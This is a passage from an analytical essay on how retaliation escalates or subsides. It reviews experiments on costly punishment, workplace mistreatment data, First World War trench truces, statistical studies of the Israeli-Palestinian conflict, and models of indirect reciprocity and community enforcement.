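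People who saw more malice reported a stronger wish to harass the player in return, for example by insulting them or spoiling their game. In Velez and colleagues' statistical analysis, the cues affected this wish by changing how much trolling people perceived. The evidence that the cues changed perceptions is stronger than the evidence that perceptions changed the wish to retaliate, because the researchers assigned only the cues at random. Some participants may simply have been both quicker to see malice and keener to retaliate. The dance was also staged and had no true motive, so the experiment can't show how often people are wrong about malice.

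It does suggest that people mistake friendly acts for hostile ones more often than the reverse. A newcomer who has heard that a community is toxic will see more provocation in it, and anyone who retaliates gives the next person more reason to believe the same. With this bias, two tit-for-tat players would be at peace for even less than the quarter of the time calculated earlier.

Records of real games fit this account. *For whom the gamer trolls* (2019) analysed complete trolling incidents and found that the chat messages of trolls' teammates closely resembled those of the trolls, and that victims could become perpetrators extremely quickly. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez found in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (2025) that exposure to toxic behaviour in Call of Duty matches made players more likely to behave similarly before the match ended.

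### Retaliation at work

Greco, Whitson and colleagues (2019) studied whether office workers who meet every day match each other's bad behaviour or escalate it. In *An Eye for an Eye?*, they combined 246 samples, totalling 96,930 people, from studies that had measured both how badly one party behaved and how badly another behaved in response.

They had 348 people with recent work experience rate the severity of various harmful acts, then sorted the standard questionnaires into three levels: minor (such as incivility), moderate (such as bullying) and severe (such as violence). The table gives the correlation between each level of mistreatment and each level of response, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

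| Mistreatment | Minor response | Moderate response | Severe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| **Moderate** | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| **Severe** | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Mistreatment at each level of severity correlates most strongly with a response of the same severity, though in some cases the correlation with harsher responses is almost as strong. For minor mistreatment, the differences between the three levels of response are not statistically significant. Moderate mistreatment correlates more strongly with severe responses than with minor ones.

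These figures don't measure how often people match or escalate, and they can't be used to estimate k₁ and k₂. The correlation would be perfect whether every worker returned exactly as much harm as they had received or exactly twice as much.

Greco and colleagues also compared how often mistreatment and responses to it occurred in different samples. Where minor mistreatment was more common, so were minor responses, and the same was true of moderate mistreatment and moderate responses. More frequent mistreatment did not go with harsher responses. Responses were also rare, with people who faced minor mistreatment reporting minor acts in return about once a year on average. This doesn't look like runaway escalation, although the researchers had too few studies to check whether people put up with slights until they reach a breaking point and then retaliate much more harshly.

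In nine of twelve comparisons, mistreatment was about as closely related to bad behaviour towards others, such as colleagues or family members, as to bad behaviour towards the person responsible. Because harm to others falls outside the original quarrel, it lowers k₁ or k₂ between the two people, but it may start another quarrel.

None of the studies was an experiment. Greco and colleagues mostly had to accept the original researchers' view of who acted first, so some of the "responses" may have been provocations. The correlations were about as strong in studies that measured the two sides' behaviour at different times, which is some evidence for the assumed order.

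### From fingers and videos to real quarrels

The experiments may be too unlike real quarrels to predict how those quarrels develop, an objection that seems largely right for the force experiment. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, a later study, confirms that people press too hard with their own finger but not when they control a motor with a joystick or slider. Someone who sends a cruel message or imposes a tariff doesn't judge its force by the feeling in their finger. The bodily mechanism may explain why a shoving match gets rougher, but it gives no reason to expect trade wars to grow by 38% a turn.

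The growth rate can't stay constant for long. At 38% a turn, the harm would be more than 600 times as great after twenty turns. In the experiment, the forces stayed small and participants lost nothing by pressing harder. In a fight, each further blow brings a greater risk of injury or arrest, which gives people more reason to hold back. If k₁k₂ falls as the harm rises, the quarrel stops escalating when the product reaches 1.

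Laboratory conditions can also make escalation look milder than it is. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* points out that experimenters often hold people's ability to hurt each other constant, while real disputants can increase theirs. In many accounts of homicide, an argument turned deadly when one person fetched a weapon. Until then, the weaker person may have retaliated very little because they couldn't do more.

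Velez and colleagues' participants watched a video and only said what they would do. Players in a match have less time to weigh cues and are more worked up. They can also talk to each other, which might clear up a misunderstanding or make it worse. The workplace data avoid these problems because they concern real mistreatment, but they are weak evidence about cause. I think the evidence supports the claim that people often return more than they received without meaning to, but it does not establish a typical rate.

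### How a spiral of suspicion starts and ends

In the model with k₁ and k₂, a quarrel that grows never ends. Most real conflicts do end, including many that once seemed hopeless. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, propose an explanation in which one misunderstanding sets two groups fighting and the fighting eventually undermines the suspicion behind it. Their main model has only one size of hostile act, so the hostility persists but does not grow. (They add escalating acts in an appendix.)

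Two groups take turns, and a new representative acts each time. Each representative responds to the previous one, who came from the other group, and then makes the opening move towards the next. They see only how the previous representative seemed to treat them. A peaceful act looks hostile with a small probability π, while a hostile act always looks hostile. Each group may be normal or made up of aggressors who always attack, and at the start each assigns probability μ₀ to the other being aggressive.

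Two normal representatives play a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers peace if the other is peaceful and hostility if the other is hostile. Lowering T from 5 to 2 in the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, while keeping R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, produces such a game. Suppose also that μ₀ is 20% and π is 1%.

The spiral then develops as follows:

1. A normal representative of Ben's group acts peacefully, but Anna, the next representative, misreads the act as hostile. She responds with hostility.
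2. Anna can't tell a misreading from real aggression. Because misreadings are rare, she concludes that Ben's group is probably aggressive, and she is hostile towards its next representative too.
3. That representative sees real hostility but doesn't know that it began with a mistake. They draw the same conclusion about Anna's group, and the hostility continues.
4. As time passes, it becomes more and more likely that somebody has misread something. Two normal groups could therefore easily be fighting by now, so the fighting says less and less about whether the other side is aggressive.
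5. Eventually, a representative considers the other group harmless enough to try a peaceful act. If the other group is normal and reads the act correctly, peace returns until the next misreading.

The probability that the groups have had at least one misreading by turn t is 1 − (1 − π)ᵗ. A representative who sees hostility in turn t therefore believes that the other group is aggressive with probability

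μₜ = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)].

A peaceful opening earns 3 points if the next representative is normal and reads it correctly, and nothing otherwise. A hostile opening always earns 1 point. Peace is worth trying if 3 × 0.99 × (1 − μₜ) is at least 1, where 0.99 is the probability that a normal representative reads the opening correctly and μₜ is the probability that the representative is not normal. This holds when μₜ is no more than about 66.3%.

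| Turn | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that the other group is aggressive, after seeing hostility** | 96.2% | 83.6% | 72.3% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

The representative in turn 14 tries peace whatever they have seen. Aggressors would never do so, so the next representative can treat a hostile signal as fresh evidence, and the calculation starts again. The next attempt comes in turn 28. Because these attempts come at fixed turns, a spiral that starts in turn 2 lasts much longer than one that starts in turn 12.

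Fighting lasts longer on average if mutual hostility does less harm, if being exploited does more harm, if peace brings smaller benefits, or if the groups distrust each other more at the start. When misreadings are rarer, fewer spirals start, but each apparent attack is stronger evidence of bad intentions, and trust takes longer to return. With the numbers above, two normal groups would still spend about 6% of their time in conflict even if π were almost zero.

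The result depends on several assumptions. The groups must start with enough trust to try peace, so μ₀ must be below the threshold. They must also be unable to find out how the fighting began. If Anna's group learned that its own act had started the quarrel, it would know that the other side's hostility was only a response, and it would make peace at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that peace attempts still recur, though not at regular intervals, if representatives remember a fixed number of past signals. They contrast this with a model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti in which information keeps accumulating and the groups end in either permanent war or permanent peace.

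Each representative also acts only once, so nobody holds back now to improve their reputation later. If these short-lived players faced a prisoner's dilemma, they would always defect. The model therefore does not explain how two tit-for-tat players could escape alternating retaliation. It applies to people who would rather be at peace with a peaceful neighbour than attack one, but are unsure which kind of neighbour they have. The model also works if the representatives don't know the date. In that case, they try peace with a constant probability each time they see hostility, and the spirals end at irregular times.

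Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main historical example is Colombia. In 1948, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán set off riots in Bogotá. The Conservatives saw the riots as a Liberal move against them, and the two sides went to war. The war gave way to a power-sharing agreement in 1957, which some of the most hard-line leaders helped bring about. The political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn stresses that both parties had learned they could cooperate, which fits the model. But Hartlyn also mentions their "mutual horror and fear" at the violence, which could have led them to compromise even if neither had changed its mind about the other's intentions.

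## Feuds in the laboratory and in war

In the basic game, a victim who defects against a persistent enemy gets 1 point a round instead of none, so retaliating benefits the victim immediately. In a feud, retaliation is often more harmful to the person who retaliates. A man who burns down a rival's barn, for example, gains nothing except the rival's loss, and he risks injury or arrest. Experimenters study such acts by letting people pay to make someone else lose money, which economists call costly punishment.

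### Paying to hurt a partner

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) added costly punishment to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment, 104 people in Boston played about 24 matches each. Every match was with a new partner, and after each round there was a 3/4 chance of another. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 or 3, depending on the session, and defecting meant taking 1 unit from the partner. In two of the four sessions, players could also pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

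| Benefit of cooperation | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of moves that were punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 units** | 21% | 52% | 7.6% |
| **3 units** | 43% | 60% | 5.8% |

People cooperated more when punishment was possible, but they earned no more on average. An act of cooperation creates 1 or 2 units for the pair, while an act of punishment destroys 5, so a few punishments can cancel the gains from many acts of cooperation.

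The people who punished most earned the least. In the session with the lower benefit, none of the five top earners ever punished. High earners usually answered a defection with a defection, as a tit-for-tat player would, while low earners were more likely to punish. Against a partner who keeps defecting, punishing leaves a player 2 units worse off in that round than defecting. Punishing could also start a fight. In one match, a player cooperated, saw the partner defect, and punished the partner for the next three rounds. The partner punished back, and after six rounds they had lost 20 and 14 units, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them 6 each.

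These results are correlations, so the punishers may have had worse partners. Dreber and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking only at what people did after a partner had defected, and the pattern remained. *When Punishment Pays* objects instead that pairs don't need punishment because tit-for-tat already works for them. In a larger group, a member who defects in response to one offender also hurts everyone who cooperated, while punishment lets members single out the offender. The article also points out that players in this experiment couldn't cooperate in any round in which they punished.

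The finding also holds when one player is stronger, at least in pairs. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, matched players who could punish severely with players who could not. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit, and in some conditions it made the punished player more likely to defect and retaliate.

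### When the target can answer

Earlier experiments had found that punishment raised cooperation in groups, but they usually gave the target no chance to retaliate. Nikiforakis (2008) gave targets that chance in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), describes the design. Four people each receive 20 units and decide how many to put into a common project. Each unit contributed pays 0.4 units to every member, which leaves the contributor 0.6 units worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 units better off. Each member ends up with 32 units if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes.

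Suppose Anna and two others contribute everything and Ben contributes nothing. Ben then has 44 units and the others have 24 each. Anna can pay 2 units to reduce Ben's income by 20%, which takes 8.8 units from him. If he retaliates in the same way, she finishes with 17.2 units and he finishes with 33.2. She is then worse off than if nobody had contributed, and he is still better off than under full cooperation.

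Nikiforakis ran ten rounds in which people could punish and ten in which they could not. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, for people who met a new group each round. The first row comes from one session with 12 people, and the second from three such sessions.

| | All rounds, without and with punishment | Last round, without and with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Target cannot answer** | 6.9, 10.4 | 2.8, 9.3 |
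| **Target can answer** | 3.6, 5.0 | 1.8, 3.1 |

(The 5.0 is the average of the three sessions' figures. The 2004 version gives 3.77, which doesn't match those figures.) The difference is clearest in the last round, when contributions had almost collapsed in the groups where targets could retaliate.

Targets retaliated after only about a quarter of the 136 punishments in these sessions. Just over half of those who retaliated returned exactly as many penalty points as they had received, and only 13% returned more, so retaliation rarely escalated as it does when people try to match a physical force. Most of the harm came from the threat of revenge, because cooperators who feared it punished free riders less. The published article reports that these groups earned less than groups that could not punish. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* reports that they still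 cooperated somewhat more than those groups.

Nikiforakis's design gave the target of punishment the last move, but real feuds have no such rule. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011), the number of punishment stages depended on what participants did, and there were few restrictions on who could punish whom or when. Participants recognised the danger of a feud and mostly chose strategies that prevented one. The rarity of open feuds in a community is therefore weak evidence that people there feel free to punish wrongdoers, since they may be leaving offences unpunished to avoid a feud.

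In a follow-up with 30 rounds, Engelmann and Nikiforakis found that punishment raised earnings when nobody could avenge it, but not when people could retaliate freely. The number of rounds matters because punishment often costs a group most at the start. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) reports that groups that could punish earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval, but their earnings then rose steadily.

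Feuds are more likely when people disagree about what counts as an offence. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening gave group members different benefits from the common project. One member could then think equal contributions were fair, while another thought equal incomes were fair. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment in these groups. Contrite tit-for-tat similarly fails when players disagree about who offended first, because the target doesn't accept the punishment as deserved.

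### Truces between the trenches

Axelrod's best-known example of tit-for-tat outside the laboratory comes from the Western Front in the First World War. He relied on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had studied soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs. On quiet stretches of the front, British, French and German units often avoided killing each other for weeks at a time, against their commanders' wishes. Soldiers called this "live and let live".

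The truces could begin without any agreement. Both sides stopped firing to eat at about the same hours, and each saw that the other had stopped. Units also left the enemy's ration parties alone, because the enemy could easily shell their own in return. Gunners fired to satisfy headquarters, but at the same place and time each day so that everyone could keep clear. The front hardly moved, and the same units faced each other long enough for each side to return the other's restraint. When a battalion left the line, its men explained the arrangement to their replacements.

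Both sides also showed that they could do harm if they chose. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. French soldiers told a British officer that they never fired first but fired two shots for every one that came over. A British soldier wrote that the Germans returned three rifle grenades for each one his side sent.

If both sides had always returned two or three times what they received, every incident would have grown into a battle. Axelrod suggests two reasons why this seldom happened. The side that started the trouble could recognise the heavier reply as a penalty and not retaliate, and many shots missed, which reduced the harm done.

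Commanders ended open truces, such as those at Christmas 1914, by threatening soldiers with courts martial. Silent truces were harder to stop, because a general could not tell from a distance whether a rifleman was aiming to miss. Headquarters solved this problem by ordering raids, in which parties of 10 to 200 men attacked the enemy's trenches and had to bring back prisoners or account for their own casualties. Soldiers couldn't fake a raid, and the victims retaliated, so units that wanted peace could no longer offer it.

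### Were the soldiers in a prisoner's dilemma?

Axelrod argued that killing enemies always helped a unit in the short run, whether or not the enemy was shooting, because it weakened an opponent the unit might have to fight in a major battle. This would make T > R and P > S. Each unit also preferred a quiet sector to constant shooting, so R > P.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected that a soldier in a trench had little to gain by shooting. He has to expose himself to shoot and may give away his position, and killing one enemy hardly affects his own chance of surviving the war. If he is safer keeping his head down, R is greater than T and he needs no threat of retaliation to stop him from shooting.

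One can check the objection by asking how each side ranks the four payoffs. The table assumes R > P except in the last row.

| Attack a peaceful opponent? | Fight back if attacked? | Game | What keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, T > R | Yes, P > S | Prisoner's dilemma | Fear of later retaliation |
| Yes, T > R | No, S > P | Chicken | Fear of a costly fight |
| No, R > T | Yes, P > S | Coordination game | Trust that the other side will hold its fire |
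| No, R > T | No, S > P | No dilemma | Each side's own interest |
| Prefers mutual fighting to peace, P > R | | Not a prisoner's dilemma | Nothing, for the side that wants to fight |

Gelman's ranking seems more plausible for a single rifleman. The advantage Axelrod describes belongs to the whole sector, and the man who fires gets a tiny part of it while taking most of the risk. His unit may also have moved elsewhere before the major battle. Gunners several kilometres behind the line risked less by firing, so T > R is more believable for them. The generals may not have preferred peace. They expected to win by wearing the enemy down, which puts them in the last row.

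The displays of marksmanship support Axelrod, since soldiers wouldn't have needed to deter an enemy who had no reason to shoot. But that reason could have come from headquarters. Suppose that peace is worth 3 points to a soldier and that firing on a quiet trench is worth 2.5 because of the danger. If his officers reward aggression or punish inaction by more than half a point, firing becomes worth more than peace (T exceeds R) and the soldiers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The truces are good evidence that enemies can settle into restraint without talking, but weaker evidence that tit-for-tat overcame a temptation to attack, because that temptation may have come mostly from the soldiers' own side.

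### Who retaliated in the Second Intifada?

Historians of the trenches had soldiers' own explanations of why they fired, but for many later conflicts researchers have worked from dates and numbers of deaths. The Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000, killed more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis by January 2005. In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) asked whether deaths on one side predicted later deaths on the other.

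They used vector autoregression, which here predicts each side's deaths on a given day from both sides' deaths over the previous 14 days. Statisticians say that Israeli deaths "Granger-cause" Palestinian deaths if including earlier Israeli deaths predicts later Palestinian deaths better than earlier Palestinian deaths do alone. The name is misleading, because something can help predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer does with a storm.

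Jaeger and Paserman found that Israeli deaths predicted later Palestinian deaths, but not the reverse. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least as strong about 4% of the time for the Israeli response and 23% of the time for the Palestinian one. They concluded that Israel responded predictably to violence and that the two sides were not in a tit-for-tat cycle.

*Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher, 2010) used data up to 2007 and counted rocket fire from Gaza as well as deaths. After Israeli forces killed Palestinians, rocket fire rose sharply, and so did the probability that Palestinians would kill any Israelis, though not the number they killed. Most rockets kill nobody, so a study that counts only deaths misses most retaliation by rocket.

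Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, argued that the pattern of violence might have changed during the period, which would make a single set of estimates misleading. They also objected that the model's errors were far from the bell-shaped distribution that the usual significance tests assume. Haushofer and colleagues, in *Reply to Golan et al* (2011), answered the first point by citing a standard test for such changes and the adjustments they had made for each year.

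The second problem is visible in the daily death counts. No Israelis were killed on 81% of days and no Palestinians on 39%, while a few days had many deaths. In *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock reanalysed Jaeger and Paserman's data with models designed for counts that are mostly zero, and found that both sides retaliated. They got the same result from the original kind of model after dropping time lags that added little. A model with 14 separate lags can miss a real response because it spreads a small amount of evidence over too many estimates.

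Asali and colleagues show that the original test gives false alarms about twice as often as it should, and they blame this for Jaeger and Paserman's failure to find Palestinian retaliation. But too many false alarms would make a researcher more likely to find retaliation that wasn't there. Asali and colleagues' evidence about the lags is a better explanation for the failure.

They also estimated that Israeli forces eventually killed about 1.28 Palestinians in response to each Israeli death, and that Palestinians killed about 0.086 Israelis in response to each Palestinian death. These numbers correspond to k₁ and k₂ in the model of escalation. Their product is about 0.11, far below 1, so an exchange of reprisals would have died out quickly if nothing else had restarted it.

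The same figures roughly indicate how much of the killing was retaliatory. On average, 0.63 Israelis and 2.05 Palestinians died each day. At the estimated rates, responses to Israeli deaths would account for 0.8 Palestinian deaths a day (39% of the total), and responses to Palestinian deaths would account for 0.18 Israeli deaths a day (28%). It is therefore possible that both sides were retaliating and that most of the deaths still had other causes.

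### Exchanges of fire around Gaza

*Mostly Deterred* (Abrahams, Berman and colleagues, 2020) used United Nations security reports that recorded the time of each attack, often to within five minutes. Daily totals don't show who fired first on a given day or when a fight had ended. Between June 2007 and the end of 2014, the reports listed 16,475 rockets and mortar shells from Gaza and 8,653 Israeli airstrikes. The researchers treated attacks as part of the same episode unless at least two days without any attacks separated them.

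This gave 312 episodes, of which militants in Gaza started 284. Israel did not respond in 183 of those and retaliated in the other 101. The militants then fired again in 82 of those 101. Retaliation seldom ended an episode at once, but most episodes in which Israel retaliated ended within a week.

Militants in Gaza fired first in 91% of episodes and last in 85%. If revenge had connected the episodes, Israel would usually have started the next one, because it had usually suffered the last attack. The calm between episodes also lasted about as long whether or not Israel had retaliated, with medians of 3.1 to 3.7 days. Abrahams and colleagues applied vector autoregression to the same attacks, and the results indicated that both sides were caught in a continuing cycle. They argue that the method correctly detected retaliation within episodes but wrongly connected separate ones.

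The episodes can misclassify revenge, because an act of revenge that takes more than two days counts as a new and unprovoked attack. The two-day limit is based on reports that named the attack being avenged, and these included only 26 launches by Palestinians. The main results still held when the researchers required seven or 14 days of calm. The calm after retaliation is also hard to interpret, because Israel was more likely to retaliate after heavier fire or longer-range rockets. Without retaliation, those episodes might have led to a shorter calm than the others.

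Abrahams and colleagues conclude that Israel achieved "narrow deterrence", meaning that it limited the worst attacks while tolerating small ones. There is good evidence that Israel punished large attacks more often. It is less certain that this prevented larger ones, because there is no record of attacks that never took place.

Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, estimated how much force each side used in response to a given amount from the other. They found that episodes calmed down, but only to a persistent low level of violence. This can happen if each side always does 2 units of harm plus half of what it last suffered. After an attack of 10 units, the replies are 7, 5.5, 4.75 and so on, approaching 4. They don't fall to zero because each side would do 2 units of harm even if it had suffered none. They also found that Israeli missile defences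 made the Gazan response less aggressive, so a defence that weakens attacks can reduce retaliation without any new threat.

### Retaliation, common causes and standing plans

Two sides can appear to be retaliating when neither is reacting to the other. Suppose Ben's group attacks every tenth day and Anna's group attacks the day after, each following a plan made months earlier. Vector autoregression would show Anna's group responding strongly to Ben's. A disputed election or a new blockade could produce a similar pattern if it angered both groups and one took a day longer to organise.

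Asali and colleagues believe they can rule out such explanations, because their model's errors on one day did not predict its errors on later days, as they usually would if a lasting outside cause were at work. But the check does less to exclude short-lived causes, or attacks launched because one side expects the other to act. If an army strikes on Monday to prevent an attack it expects on Tuesday, and the attack happens anyway, it looks like retaliation for the strike.

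In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied how the United States, the Soviet Union and China responded to one another. They used records of several decades of diplomatic and military events, scored from friendly to hostile, and applied vector autoregression to all three countries together. Including the third country matters because a Soviet move towards Washington might be a reaction to something China had done. They found that reciprocity was common, with governments tending to answer friendly acts with friendlier behaviour and hostile acts with more hostile behaviour.

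In a 1991 article, they compared reciprocity with two other explanations. "Routine" means that a government mostly repeats what it did before, as a bureaucracy with a standing policy would. "Rational expectations" means that it acts on what it thinks the others are about to do. Vector autoregression includes a government's own earlier behaviour because this helps to separate routine from reciprocity. Expectations are much harder to separate, because researchers usually can't date a government's predictions as they can its actions.

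Real retaliation can also escape detection. Armed groups have reason to vary their timing so that the enemy can't prepare. During the Second Intifada, Israeli forces could respond within hours, while roadblocks slowed Palestinian groups. Israeli forces also stopped some Palestinian attacks before anyone died. Such delays and failures can make retaliation look random in a table of daily deaths.

Even a well-timed response may target people outside the quarrel. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* (2024) estimates that attacks on civilians by the armed group ISIS peaked two days after governments made hostile statements about it, and stayed high for another two weeks. Governments may speak more harshly when they already expect attacks, so the statements may not have caused all the attacks.

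Chance can help to separate these explanations. Two rockets fired on the same orders may differ only in where they land, one on a house and the other in a field. A standing plan or the effects of a blockade would continue in the same way after either. If the other side responds more strongly when the rocket happens to kill someone, that is much better evidence of retaliation than the order of events alone. It would still not establish who was to blame for the conflict. As Discover's *Israel and Palestine are Both Fighting Back...?* points out, that is a historical and ethical question that cannot be answered from daily records of shooting.

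## When a bystander has reason to join or to intervene

Suppose Ben insults Anna in front of their colleagues and she insults him back. Chloe, one of the colleagues, has not been insulted, so she cannot use tit-for-tat to decide what to do. She can join by adding a hostile act on one side, intervene by trying to stop the exchange, stay and say nothing, or leave.

A bystander who means to intervene may end up joining the exchange. Kim, in *Understanding the Bystander Audience in Online Incivility Encounters*, counts confronting an attacker as direct intervention and reporting the attacker to a moderator as indirect intervention. But Kim also describes readers who, perhaps meaning to intervene, confronted an offensive commenter with insults of their own and turned the discussion into a brawl.

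### How onlookers judge a retaliator

Tit-for-tat players respond to what a partner has done to them, but people also respond to what a partner has done to others, which theorists call indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled it in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* with a rule called image scoring. In each encounter, one person can give up c to provide a benefit b to someone they will probably never meet again. Everyone has a score, which rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. Each person helps only partners whose score reaches a certain level.

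Helping can benefit the helper even if the recipient never returns the help, because a better score brings help from others. This works only if the chance of knowing a stranger's score is greater than c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If the recipient gains five times what the helper gives up, people must know the scores of more than a fifth of the strangers they meet.

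Refusing to help is milder than an insult, but both are defections, and in both cases observers must decide how to judge someone who defects against a wrongdoer. Under image scoring they consider only the act, while under standing they also consider whom it was done to.

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) set out four such rules in a simpler form, in which a person's reputation is either good or bad. Suppose Ben defects against Anna, Chloe then defects against Ben, and Dan then has to deal with Chloe. Everyone starts with a good reputation, sees everything, and defects only against people with a bad reputation.

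| | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben's name after defecting against Anna** | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| **Chloe's name after defecting against Ben** | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| **Dan's move towards Chloe** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Dan's name afterwards** | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| **Chloe's name if she had cooperated with Ben** | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

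Under image scoring, Chloe becomes the next target even though she defected only against a cheat. Dan defects against her and loses his good reputation, so the next person defects against him. *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (2023) describes this as a chain reaction. In Nowak and Sigmund's original version, Chloe might escape it if she had already helped often enough. With a score of 3, she could refuse Ben, drop to 2, and still get help from anyone who requires a score of at least zero.

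Under simple standing and stern judging, the chain stops at Dan, because he regards Chloe's defection as justified. *A tale of two defectors* shows that when people make mistakes, standing can support cooperation but image scoring cannot.

The last row of the table matters most to a bystander. Under simple standing, Chloe keeps her good name whether she punishes Ben or treats him kindly. Under stern judging, she has to punish him, because kindness would make her a wrongdoer too. This gives an onlooker who must deal with the offender a strong reason to take sides in a quarrel. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that stern judging emerged from natural selection and mutation in their model, and they attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity. Under shunning, any dealing with Ben ruins Chloe's name, so she does best to avoid him if she can.

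### When onlookers disagree about who is in the wrong

Under the standing norm, Chloe keeps her good reputation only if observers agree that Ben deserved what she did. The table assumes that everyone always agrees, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calls "a strong idealization".

Suppose instead that Ben treated Anna well, but Chloe misread what he did. She defects against him in good faith. Everyone else sees her defect against a man with a good reputation, so they give her a bad one, and Dan defects against her. Most people think Dan was right. Chloe, and anyone who shares her view of Ben, thinks Dan attacked someone who had done nothing wrong. One misreading has produced two groups that disagree about Ben, Chloe and Dan, and they will also disagree about anyone who deals with them.

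Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations of 50 people who formed their own opinions of one another. Each person saw 90% of other people's acts and misread 5% of those, and help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. People could follow a reputation rule, always cooperate or always defect, and they tended to copy whoever was doing well. Each reputation rule was tested separately. Averaged over time, 0.5% of the population followed simple standing when that was the rule available, and practically none followed stern judging when it was. Defectors made up more than 99% in both cases.

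One weakness of simple standing is that it can give hostile people a good reputation. A person who defects against everyone will sometimes defect against another wrongdoer, and observers consider this justified. In a population split equally among simple-standing players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, the simple-standing players thought well of 31% of the defectors. Someone who attacks everybody online or in an office may gain defenders in the same way.

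Eighty-nine percent of the population followed a related rule, consistent standing. Under this rule, a person with a good reputation loses it by helping a wrongdoer, while two people with bad reputations should cooperate with each other. Even when consistent standing was common, people rarely cooperated more than 65% of the time.

Murase and Hilbe explain such results with one number, h_G, the probability that a second observer thinks well of a person given that the first one does. If opinions are completely independent, Chloe can't use her own view of Ben to predict how an observer will judge her treatment of him. She then does best either to help everyone or to help nobody, and no norm of helping only the deserving is evolutionarily stable.

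Under stern judging, an observer approves of Chloe for helping someone she thinks well of if the observer agrees with her about that person, and disapproves otherwise. Leaving aside errors in judging her act, her help pays off only if

(2h_G − 1)b > c.

If the benefit of help is five times what the helper gives up, h_G must be above 60%, and if it is twice what the helper gives up, h_G must be above 75%. When everyone watches the same acts but each person occasionally misjudges one, h_G under stern judging falls to 50%, so stern judging fails however large the benefit is.

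Under simple standing, h_G stays at about 98% in the same conditions, but the rule is stable only if the benefit of help is less than about twice its cost. When everyone follows the rule, bad reputations come largely from isolated errors. If Chloe thinks badly of Ben, there is roughly an even chance that another observer thinks well of him and blames her for refusing to help him. When a good reputation is valuable enough, she is safer helping everyone, but a population that helps everyone can be exploited. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, the benefit was five times the cost, well above this limit.

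Gossip can bring opinions closer together. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, points to another remedy for differing opinions, judging people on a scale instead of simply as good or bad. Without help like this, a bystander who alone notices an offence has good reason not to punish it, since others may see only her attack.

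### Punishing everyone, a group or one offender

Reputation rules require people to recognise each other. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori studied what can happen when they don't. In his model, members of a community meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma without knowing who their partner is. Anyone whose partner defects starts defecting against everyone. This deters cheating because defection would spread through the community and eventually reach the cheat.

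In a group of 16 who form new pairs each round, one defector becomes two after the first round, then on average about four after the second, seven after the third and eleven after the fourth. Nearly all of these defectors were bystanders to the original offence who met a defector and then defected against others who had no part in it.

The threat to respond to a defection by spreading it may not be credible, because a victim could keep cooperating to slow the spread. Lecture notes from Northwestern University (2023) on Kandori's work and a 1994 article by Glenn Ellison explain how milder punishment can solve this. The longer punishment is likely to last, the more reason people have to cooperate before anyone defects, but the more reason a victim has to slow the spread instead of joining it. In Ellison's version, the whole community returns to cooperation whenever an occasional random signal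 appears that everyone can see. If people are patient enough, the signal can be frequent enough for victims to carry out the threat and rare enough to deter the first defection.

In *Enforcing social norms*, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) extend community enforcement to other games by adding an initial phase in which one side builds trust by resisting the temptation to cheat. Such schemes matter most where people know little about each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *Sustaining Cooperation* that members of a small group can watch each other and punish or exclude only the offender.

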